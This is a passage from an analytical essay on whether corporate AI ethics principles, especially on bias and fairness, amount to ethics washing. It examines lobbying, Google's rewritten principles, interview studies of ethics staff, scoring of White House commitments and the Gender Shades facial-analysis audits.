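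The counts are weak evidence of ethics washing, which requires a company to advertise its ethics. A company that almost never uses the word is hardly doing that. The counts also don't show OpenAI abandoning the word, since its website used "ethics" most often in 2024. Because they are raw totals, some of the rise in "safety" reflects OpenAI publishing more, and some of the 2019 mentions refer to software called Safety Gym. Nor do the counts measure how seriously a company treats bias, since it could address bias under the heading of safety or ignore it while writing about ethics every week. The study's best evidence of washing is the misleading tags, which are a minor matter.

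The study shows which subjects OpenAI presents to the public. If a company mainly describes its responsibilities as preventing dangerous outcomes, a rejected job applicant may find few commitments in its statements to hold it to. Checking this properly would require tracking the company's use of the words "fairness", "bias" and "discrimination" over time and comparing it with the company's published tests.

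### What companies asked lawmakers for

SAP came close to saying outright that it wanted voluntary rules instead of law. In 2018, the year it published its AI principles, it proposed a global code of conduct for AI, which it called a "market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation" (quoted in De Laat). SAP also told European policymakers that existing law was robust enough and warned them against rushing into new legislation. The European Commission continued anyway, and SAP joined the expert group that advised it.

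Microsoft took the opposite public position. In July 2018 it called for a law on facial recognition, a technology that critics had attacked for making more mistakes with women and people with dark skin. It argued that without a legal minimum, companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success. This is the collective-action argument again, and it means a company has a selfish reason to want regulation, because a law would bind its rivals too.

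Microsoft also had a lot of influence over the law it got. In December 2018 it published a list of what facial recognition legislation should contain. Washington, its home state, passed a law in March 2020 with very similar requirements, written by Joe Nguyen, a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The company had opposed any outright ban. De Laat calls this an apparent case of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. But the law does require government agencies that use facial recognition to make their suppliers allow independent tests for unfair differences in performance between groups. Microsoft's influence probably helped keep the technology on sale, but it also helped turn a vague promise about bias into a legal duty that can be tested.

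Companies sometimes ask for weaker rules through trade associations, which makes each company's position harder to determine. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in 2023 that the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, SAP and Workday, had called independent audits "not feasible" because the auditing field was too new and lacked standards. All three companies had promised fairness or the absence of bias in some form. The objection had some merit, since nobody had settled how to audit such tools. But if outsiders cannot yet check hiring software for bias, customers and applicants have little reason to rely on the vendors' assurances.

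Colorado is the most recent example. In 2024 it passed a law to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by imposing duties on companies that develop or use AI. The legislature postponed the law, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), companies must comply with the new version from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its results.

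The lobbying then moved to the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to wait at least twelve months between publishing its final rules and applying them. Failing that, the Chamber wanted a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked for a chance to correct breaches before enforcement, an estimate of the cost to businesses, and a narrower test of when software counts as having influenced a decision. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology companies and banks also pressed for changes. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

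Some of the Chamber's complaints are fair. The final rules were due shortly before the deadline, and the attorney general had only informally assured companies that enforcement would be lenient at first. But a narrower test of influence could exempt some hiring tools from the rules, and a delay would leave applicants relying on voluntary promises for another year. The Chamber says it represents the interests of more than three million businesses, so we can't tell from its letter what any particular company with a fairness principle wanted.

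*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law in April 2026. This isn't a good example of ethics washing, because xAI has promoted its models as truth-seeking much more than as fair, and it opposed a rule against algorithmic discrimination openly, though it may have been wrong to do so.

### Money for research on ethics

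Companies can also influence the law indirectly, by funding the academics whom legislators consult. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made this accusation in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame described three options for governments: leaving ethics voluntary, requiring modest technical adjustments that cost companies little, and restricting or banning some uses of AI. In Ochigame's account, technology companies supported the first two, opposed the third, and funded academic work on ethics that kept the debate away from restrictions and bans.

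Technology companies do fund work on AI ethics. De Laat lists $7.5 million over five years from Facebook for an institute in Munich, $10 million over three years from Amazon for a fairness programme with the US National Science Foundation, and $20 million over ten years from IBM for a laboratory at the University of Notre Dame. Though large for an ethics department, these sums are tiny for companies of this size.

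It is harder to show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Ochigame was an insider at one laboratory and could report how its leaders worked with companies, but not how the whole field would have developed without the companies' money. The science foundation, not Amazon, chose which proposals received grants. But a funder can shape a field without controlling results, by paying for research on some questions and not others. For example, a researcher with a grant to make hiring tools fairer is unlikely to use it to study whether employers should use them at all.

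Industry had a more direct role in the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, because 12 of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote them came from companies. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that pressure from industry had removed the "red lines" from the guidelines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. One proposed red line was social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. The EU banned social scoring anyway in its 2024 AI Act.

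### How Google rewrote its promise

Google's principles are the clearest case of rewriting. The table compares the 2018 text with the version it published in February 2025.

| | 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | Seven | Three, beginning with "Bold innovation" |
| Place of unfair bias | A principle with its own heading | Part of a bullet point under the second principle |
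| Groups named | Several, with examples from race to religious belief | None |
| Methods named in the bias clause | None | Design, testing, monitoring and safeguards |
| People affected by a system | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | Feedback mechanisms |
| Uses Google rules out | Weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and others | No list |

Most of the changes weaken the promise. A rejected applicant could have quoted the old text to ask for an explanation or an appeal, though nobody had to provide one. The new text mentions neither. Google also dropped its admission that fair and unfair biases can be hard to tell apart. The new wording is better in one respect, because it connects avoiding unfair bias to testing and monitoring, which an outsider could at least ask about.

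Wagner's conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously included a stable list of standards, but Google's list lasted less than seven years. A company should be able to revise its principles as it learns, and Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach. But Google made this revision alone, without giving the people the old text protected a say. The bias clause has at least been stable since then. ConductAtlas' *Avoid unfair bias in AI systems* records the same words on Google's site on 24 September 2026.

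Google gave reasons for the revision that had nothing to do with bias. In its announcement, which Common Dreams (2025) quoted, Google said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should cooperate to protect people, promote growth and support national security. These reasons help to explain why Google removed its ban on weapons work, since defence contracts are valuable, but not why it shortened a paragraph about race and gender.

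Political pressure may better explain Google's change to its AI principles. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed an order calling for AI free of "engineered social agendas". Google published its new principles on 4 February. The next day it told employees it was ending its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups, and mentioned recent court decisions and presidential orders that affected it as a federal contractor. In March, Kyle Wiggers of *TechCrunch* reported that Google had also removed words such as "equity" and "marginalized communities" from the web page of a team working on responsible AI. In some places it had replaced "diverse" with "varied" or "all".

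US agencies changed their language in the same period. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary technical standards, had sent its AI research partners a new agreement. In it, the institute dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". That July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the institute to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) describes a July 2026 federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed it.

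The timing makes political pressure plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google may have been working on its revision for months, and a shorter set of principles would have lost some detail anyway. Microsoft, also a large federal contractor, still lists fairness first, so the government was not forcing companies to remove it. Profit and politics are hard to separate, because a company that annoys the government may lose contracts, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. Better-informed customers might bring the old wording back if Google was responding to its customers. If it was responding to the government, critics who want the state to enforce fairness would be relying on the same government that gave companies a reason to say less about it.

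The phrase Google kept is convenient because both sides of a political dispute can cite it. The old text named the groups Google was particularly worried about, so it was harder to read as a promise not to favour anyone by race.

### The companies that did something

De Laat provides the most detailed evidence against accusing all companies of ethics washing. He searched the web for what each of his 24 companies had published about putting its principles into practice. Seven, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing he could find on either implementation or regulation.

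He looked first at how the companies governed themselves. Fourteen had announced no concrete steps, and two had only made their teams more diverse. Eight had set up an ethics committee or similar body, but just three of these (SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind) also had a panel of outside advisers. The companies did slightly better on practical help for engineers. Half had produced no training materials or software tools. Of the rest, four offered training, three had added small tools to their existing products, and five had done both.

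Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest. Each had built and released open-source software that lets developers compare a model's results across groups. IBM's toolkit offered a choice of fairness metrics and about ten techniques for reducing bias. Some change the training data, others change how the model learns, and others adjust its decisions afterwards. Google's tool let a developer choose a definition of fairness and see how the cutoff for each group would have to move. The three companies also proposed standard documents in which a developer records what a dataset contains or how well a model works for different groups.

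De Laat cleared the three companies of mere ethics washing because of this work. He is right that a company interested only in appearances would not need to pay for years of research and then give the results away. The hiring vendor could use the free tools to discover that its product missed most of the qualified people in group B. De Laat acknowledges that the companies also gain from releasing the tools, because outside programmers improve the code and may become customers.

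His conclusion is narrower than it may sound, however. By "mere" ethics washing he means activity that yields nothing of value, so any useful piece of software would refute the charge. He relied on what companies had published about themselves, and he acknowledges that he could not find out whether an ethics committee had ever stopped a project or whether the companies' own products had become fairer. For most of the 24 companies, he found little or no evidence that they had acted on their promises.

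The ten companies counted as backing government regulation had all published a position on it, but SAP's was that Europe needed no new AI law. The six American companies all supported some regulation, but only for particular uses. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Google had come to support it mostly because of the controversy over facial recognition, while Intel and Facebook were mainly concerned with privacy. In the positions De Laat lists, no company called for rules on hiring software. Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool in 2017 because it was biased against women, but the rules it later asked for were about facial recognition.

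De Laat also argues that publishing principles did not delay regulation, since governments, campaigners and academics kept demanding it throughout. This shows that the companies didn't stop the movement for regulation, but not how quickly legislators would have acted if no company had promised anything. Companies mostly resisted other pressure. De Laat found that none of the 24 companies had signed the declarations on responsible AI that campaigners and academics had drafted, although some of their employees signed one as individuals. The exception was in mid-2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, when Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to the police and IBM left the business.

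### Why motive is hard to prove

Outsiders rarely see the discussions in which a company decides to publish its principles. The company may also have no single motive, because the people involved may want different things. The engineers who built IBM's fairness toolkit, for example, could have sincerely wanted to reduce bias while the marketing department saw the toolkit as an advertisement and the lobbyists saw it as an argument against a law.

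Leaks occasionally reveal part of what companies discuss internally. In 2018 the *New York Times* published emails from Google employees about Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Fei-Fei Li, then a senior AI scientist at Google, had urged colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when they announced the contract, warning that the press would seize on the idea of AI weapons. Thousands of employees later protested against the contract. In early June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published its AI principles within a week.

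This is strong evidence that Google was worried about its reputation when it wrote the principles. But that worry also produced a real change. Google gave up the contract and promised to stay out of weapons, though it dropped the promise in 2025. Bias is less likely than weapons work to provoke such a reaction, because employees can recognise a Pentagon contract much more easily than a gap in error rates.

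A rejected applicant has less reason to care about the vendor's motive than about whether it keeps its promise. A critic can show that a company advertised fairness but didn't test for it, or opposed an audit that would have checked it, without proving intent. The public record supports some such accusations against particular companies. SAP offered a code as an alternative to law, and Google weakened the wording of its own principles. The record doesn't support the claim that corporate AI principles in general are a deliberate deception. Many companies have published a promise and nothing else, and there isn't enough evidence to judge them either way.

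## Do principles change what engineers and companies do?

A fairness principle could change what a company does, whatever the motive for publishing it. An engineer at the hiring vendor might remember the principle when a test shows a new version of the tool misses good applicants from group B, or a manager might use the principle to justify delaying a sale. Researchers have mostly looked for such effects by interviewing people who work on AI, but one team ran an experiment.

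### An experiment with a code of ethics

The ACM, one of the two large computing associations mentioned earlier, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of the participants that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

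For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, they could copy data to a personal drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Others involved, for example, collecting users' data and being honest with customers. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

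This result counts against the idea that developers will choose differently simply because they have just read a code. But the control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a vaguer reminder rather than with no reminder. If both reminders improved people's answers equally, the results would show no difference. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. In the one about copying data, 88% of the people who had not seen the code already chose to stay at the office.

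Participants faced no deadline and no manager, so their answers may have been more ethical than their behaviour at work would be. Without a manager, they also couldn't use a code for one of its main purposes, which is to give an employee a reason to refuse an order. Bias was not among the study's six themes, which were drawn from an online forum for programmers. A developer who knows that taking company data home is wrong may still not notice that a definition of a good employee disadvantages people who live far from the office.

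Research on codes of ethics in other fields has produced mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code. They also cite two that found no significant effect, including the one they modelled their own experiment on.

The researchers did find a difference linked to a news story. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's observation that hospital staff rely on earlier cases more than on high-level principles. A vendor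 might do better to teach its engineers about the British medical school's admissions program than to send them a list of values.

### What developers say about their work

Ville Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed developers about real projects for the case studies in *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019). None of the teams had discussed how their system might affect the people it concerned. One team was building a test that people could take unsupervised and that could affect the diagnosis of memory illness. Its developers thought users would not be curious about how the test worked.

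The developers had some ethical worries but didn't connect them to their current projects. They felt responsible mainly for making software without errors. The hiring tool could meet that standard by running exactly as its programmers intended and still miss most of the qualified people in group B.

Munn describes another set of Vakkuri's interviews, at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed said ethics was important, but they all said their development practices didn't take it into account. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) likewise reports that developers knew some of the aims of AI principles but seldom pursued them formally. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes two explanations from Vakkuri's work, that most writing on AI ethics is philosophical and that standard computer science courses don't teach the subject.

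These studies are small and reveal little about bias in particular. The framework in *AI Ethics in Industry* did not include fairness among its main principles. The interviews cannot show what the developers would have done without published principles, but they do show that developers can sincerely agree with a principle without connecting it to their daily work.

More recent research has similar findings. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies from 2022 to 2024 in which developers reported pressure to put performance and innovation ahead of ethics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of research, cites a 2025 survey that deals directly with bias. In that survey, *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria and colleagues asked software practitioners about fairness toolkits, such as the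 free ones from IBM and Google. The main predictors of using a toolkit were believing it would help with the job and being in the habit of using it. The survey did not test the effect of company principles, but it suggests that a vendor would achieve more by making bias checks routine than by repeating that fairness matters.

### The people whose job is ethics

Large companies often make somebody responsible for putting principles into practice. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call these people "ethics owners". They interviewed 17 people, most of them senior, who either held such a role or had taken up the cause themselves. All had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. One interviewee had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic clients. A general statement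 of values can therefore become a working rule if it is somebody's job to write one.

Nearly all the interviewees said their roles existed because of outside pressure. One said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money." That motive gives companies little reason to fix bias that nobody outside will discover. Metcalf and colleagues warn that companies may absorb ethics into beliefs the industry already holds: that the industry rewards merit, that technology can solve social problems, and that markets should decide what gets built. An ethics owner who accepts all three will find it hard to argue against selling a product.

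For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Eleven worked on responsible AI as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said their organisations acted only under pressure from the press or a regulator. Some used this to get attention in meetings by asking "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS had evidently made an impression on people outside criminal justice.

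In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, to study what happens when ethics staff ask for a change. Colleagues were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the money and the timetable, and leaders set launch dates that left little room for late changes. If nobody had set aside money for a new dataset or a fairness test, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay for it out of its own budget.

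Performance targets made this harder, because companies judged their staff on numbers such as revenue and monthly users. An engineer who spent a month reducing bias might have nothing to show for it at the annual review. One interviewee had seen product teams worry that fairness work would make their models less accurate, though the interviewee had not found that it did. Another very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This seems to have worked, but it means a product can improve without the published principle having played any part.

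When ethics staff showed engineers how to compare a model's results across groups, some engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The staff often had no answer. The vagueness described earlier is therefore a problem even for people who are willing to comply. Defenders of principles could fairly use this as evidence for their own proposal, because a company that had chosen a metric and a limit could have told its engineers what score to reach.

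Frequent reorganisations disrupted the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of an ethics or responsible AI team at their own company. Six replies are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the other accounts.

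Some efforts succeeded. Rakova and colleagues heard of volunteers who investigated possible bias in models close to release, and whose companies then set up full-time teams. A few companies had introduced regular reviews. In Ali's interviews, a small minority described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project, with a committee that had to approve sensitive uses, and mostly liked them. Others said teams accepted advice more readily when they asked for it early. These cases stand out because somebody had time set aside for the work or colleagues could not skip the process. A principle may help an employee argue for such a process, but the interviews can't show how often it does.

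All three studies depend on what ethics staff chose to tell researchers. The staff may exaggerate the obstacles they face, since they could gain authority and bigger budgets by doing so. They may also withhold information. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the worst experiences could be missing. Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees partly through personal recommendations. None of the studies measured whether any product became less biased.

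### The risk of speaking up

Without a formal process, people who raise a problem with a product take a personal risk. One of Ali's interviewees started the AI ethics work at a company but left, fearing that a problem would surface around a launch and that whoever reported it would have no protection. Several interviewees said the pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, who left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it accepted her resignation.

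Two months later, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, it shows that a technology company can investigate a breach of its internal code and punish it severely. Google's AI principles set out no comparable procedure for an employee who releases a biased product.

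Companies have also cut whole teams. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. In 2021 the team found that the site's automatic photo cropping slightly favoured white people over black people and women over men, and Twitter reduced its use of the feature. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of the team. In March 2023 *Platformer* reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020 and seven by the end. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI.

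These cuts show that a company can keep its published principles unchanged while removing people who were applying them. A customer who read only Microsoft's principles in 2022 and 2023 could not have known about the cuts. The cuts do not prove that the companies stopped testing for bias. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and a specialist who moves to a product team may have more influence there. Twitter made its cuts while laying off about half of its entire workforce.

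### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

Interviews can explain how a company works but not how common its practices are. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far 16 companies had kept their commitments. Seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Most of the commitments concern safety and security, so the overall results are evidence about whether companies keep voluntary promises in general, not about whether they reduce bias.

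Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. They searched for material each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator the material showed it had met. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

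The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The early signatories may have taken the promises more seriously, but they also included most of the largest developers, which have more staff to write public documents.

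The published figures are not fully consistent. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version gives an overall average of 54%. It gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the body of the paper gives 23%. The two figures differ because Palantir has full marks for this commitment in the detailed scores but zero in the summary. More seriously, companies that make no audio or images automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Without those points, the overall average falls to about 50%.

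The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could protect its models well without saying so, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company could also score well while behaving badly. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

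The study also has no record of what the companies were doing before they signed. Every company received the point for reporting what its models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model will do that anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have changed because of it.

The commitments mention bias, but the scores barely reflect work on it. The heading of the seventh commitment is a promise to prioritise research on the risks of AI to society, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". The sentence that spells out what the companies will do mentions safety research, privacy, children, and trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product), but not bias. Wang and colleagues took their four indicators for this commitment from that sentence,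 so none of them covers work on bias. Adobe got no point for its research on fairness because the relevant indicator covers safety research.

Two other commitments do mention bias in their detailed text.

| Commitment | What the text says about bias | What the indicator requires | Companies that received the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Bias and discrimination are among the risks to test for | Testing for all the listed risks | 2 of 16 |
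| Public reporting | Reports should discuss effects on fairness and bias | Reporting on risks to society | 7 of 16 |
| Research on risks to society | Only the heading mentions it | Nothing on bias | Not measured |

Even these indicators give little information about bias. Amazon reported red-teaming its models for fairness but received no point for coverage, because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested for other listed risks, such as a model copying itself. It received the point for reporting on risks to society, but the evidence Wang and colleagues cite concerns hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. For Anthropic, the evidence for the same point included tests for discrimination and stereotypes.

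The reporting indicator still allows a rough comparison of what companies promised with what they did. All 16 companies had agreed that their reports should discuss fairness and bias, but at most seven had published such a discussion for their main model by the end of 2024. Microsoft, which puts fairness first among its principles, was not one of them. This agrees with De Laat's finding that most companies with principles had announced few practical steps. But a company may have tested its model for bias without discussing it in the model's documents, and publishing a discussion does not show that the model is fair.

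Wang and colleagues gave companies a point for evidence that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection received it; OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not. Trust and safety covers more than bias, but the result matches what ethics staff told interviewers about their lack of authority.

### "No effect found" and "no effect"

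In the experiment on the ACM code, participants filled in a questionnaire about an imaginary company, and nobody observed how they actually worked. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, described the result carefully in a 2018 announcement by NC State, where he taught, saying they were "unable to find any effect" of the code on decisions. Munn goes further in summarizing the same experiment, writing that developers "did not alter their established ways of working".

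The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the scenario about a responsibility to report a problem, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71%) chose the first of the two answers, compared with 33 of the 56 who did not see it (59%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points lower among those who saw the code to 31 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with a code that does nothing and with one that changes the decisions of nearly a third of developers. If a code changed one answer in ten, a scenario like this would fail to detect the effect more than four times out of five. Combining the answers to all 11 scenarios might have revealed a small but consistent effect, but the researchers tested each scenario separately.

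This uncertainty is not evidence that codes work, either. The largest difference among the professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code and 50% of the others chose the first answer. Among students, the figures were 45% and 47%. With so many comparisons, a gap as large as the professionals' can easily arise by chance.

The interviews and the White House scores also lack a comparison with similar companies that made no promise, and adding more participants would not fix this. If the hiring vendor publishes a principle and its tool remains biased, the tool might have been even worse without the principle. If the tool improves, the reason might be a customer's complaint or a new law.

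A large vendor could run a better test by randomly assigning its product teams to three sets. The first would get only the written fairness principle, the second would get the principle and a compulsory bias check before release, and the third would carry on as before. The vendor would then compare how the finished tools treated each group of applicants. The interviews suggest that the compulsory check would make the most difference. If the written principle alone changed nothing across many teams, critics would have good evidence that it has no worthwhile effect.

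## When have voluntary norms worked, in AI and in other industries?

Companies sometimes make their software fairer, or stop selling it, when no law requires them to. These cases are the defenders' best evidence that voluntary norms can work. The best-documented case involves programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

### An audit that named the companies

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that roughly half the people had darker skin. Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the time overall, but it misclassified a fifth of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Bad photographs do not fully explain the gap, because the South African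 pictures were of consistent quality and *Gender Shades* reports that all of Microsoft's mistakes on them involved darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The table shows the share of people each program misclassified.

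| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0% | 8.7% |

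All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies narrowed the gap without losing overall accuracy.

AI principles do not explain this improvement well. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had already committed to fairness through the Partnership on AI, yet IBM and Microsoft were selling badly skewed programs. Amazon, which was not in the first audit, had the worst result in 2018. Megvii was not a member and did not publish its own principles until 2019, but it cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by more than any other audited company. IBM released its improved version three months before it published its "Principles for Trust and Transparency".

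Fear of law is not a much better explanation. No US law set an accuracy standard for guessing someone's sex from a photograph, and San Francisco did not pass the first American city ban on government use of facial recognition until May 2019. The companies may have worried about future rules, and Microsoft called for a facial recognition law within weeks of releasing its new version, but publicity fits the timing best. Naming several rivals at once probably helped, because any customer could then see which product was worst. Competition, which critics expect to weaken fairness work, may have encouraged it here.

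The comparison has weaknesses. It covers only five companies, and nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two could have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The named companies may have been working on new versions before they heard from the researchers. Those companies did not have the photographs, but they knew how the researchers had assembled them and could have prepared for a similar test. Raji and Buolamwini also left out faces that a program failed to detect, which would make a program that often missed dark faces look more accurate than it was.

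IBM's own results show why outside measurement mattered. In a similar test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate in the table. It had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, the kind of testing choice described earlier.

Amazon disputed the follow-up, which named it, saying that the researchers had used an old version of its software and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. The second point was fair, but it did not help the industry's case, because identification algorithms also showed racial disparities. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many were between 10 and 100 times as likely to confuse two different Asian or African American people as two different white people.

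### Facial recognition since the audit

Facial recognition has become much more accurate since then, but it still works better for some groups than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that error rates on NIST's main test in 2025 were about a third of what they were in 2020. But the most accurate program in March 2025 wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best programs, the false match rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans.

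The most extreme ratios are unreliable because they compare small groups. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. Developers could probably narrow the gap. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, and that training a program on too few people from one group can cause this. According to the federation, some leading vendors have substantially reduced their gaps over several versions, while others' gaps have grown. Vendors choose whether to submit their software to NIST, and some don't.

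By March 2026, the federation had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of black people, linked to mistaken matches. Police had often searched with a blurred image or failed to check other evidence, so a better algorithm would not have prevented every case. Publicity worked quickly on a narrow defect that the companies could fix by improving their product. It has done less about false matches, which harm people who never chose the software.

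### Products that companies gave up

Companies have also withdrawn features they could legally have kept selling. In February 2020 Google told developers, in an email published by *Business Insider*, that its image-labelling service would stop tagging people as "man" or "woman". Google said that a person's gender cannot be inferred from their appearance and cited its principle against unfair bias. This is unusually direct evidence that a fairness principle shaped a product decision, although removing two labels probably cost Google very little.

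In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that guessed people's emotions, sex and age from their faces, including the guesses about sex that it had worked to make fairer in 2018. Microsoft said that experts disagree about what emotions are and whether faces reliably reveal them, and that the features could expose people to stereotyping and discrimination. It gave existing customers a year to stop using the features and made an exception for accessibility tools such as its app for blind people.

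HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, is the closest real counterpart to the hiring vendor. It used to score applicants partly on their facial movements. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC that this was unfair and deceptive, and Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants about such analysis and get their consent. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. Its chief executive said the visual data added too little to justify the concern about it. HireVue thus gave up the most controversial and least useful part of its product, and continued to score what applicants said.

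The best-known withdrawals came in June 2020, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft put limits on facial recognition. The table also includes a later decision by Facebook that was mainly about privacy.

| Company | What it gave up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
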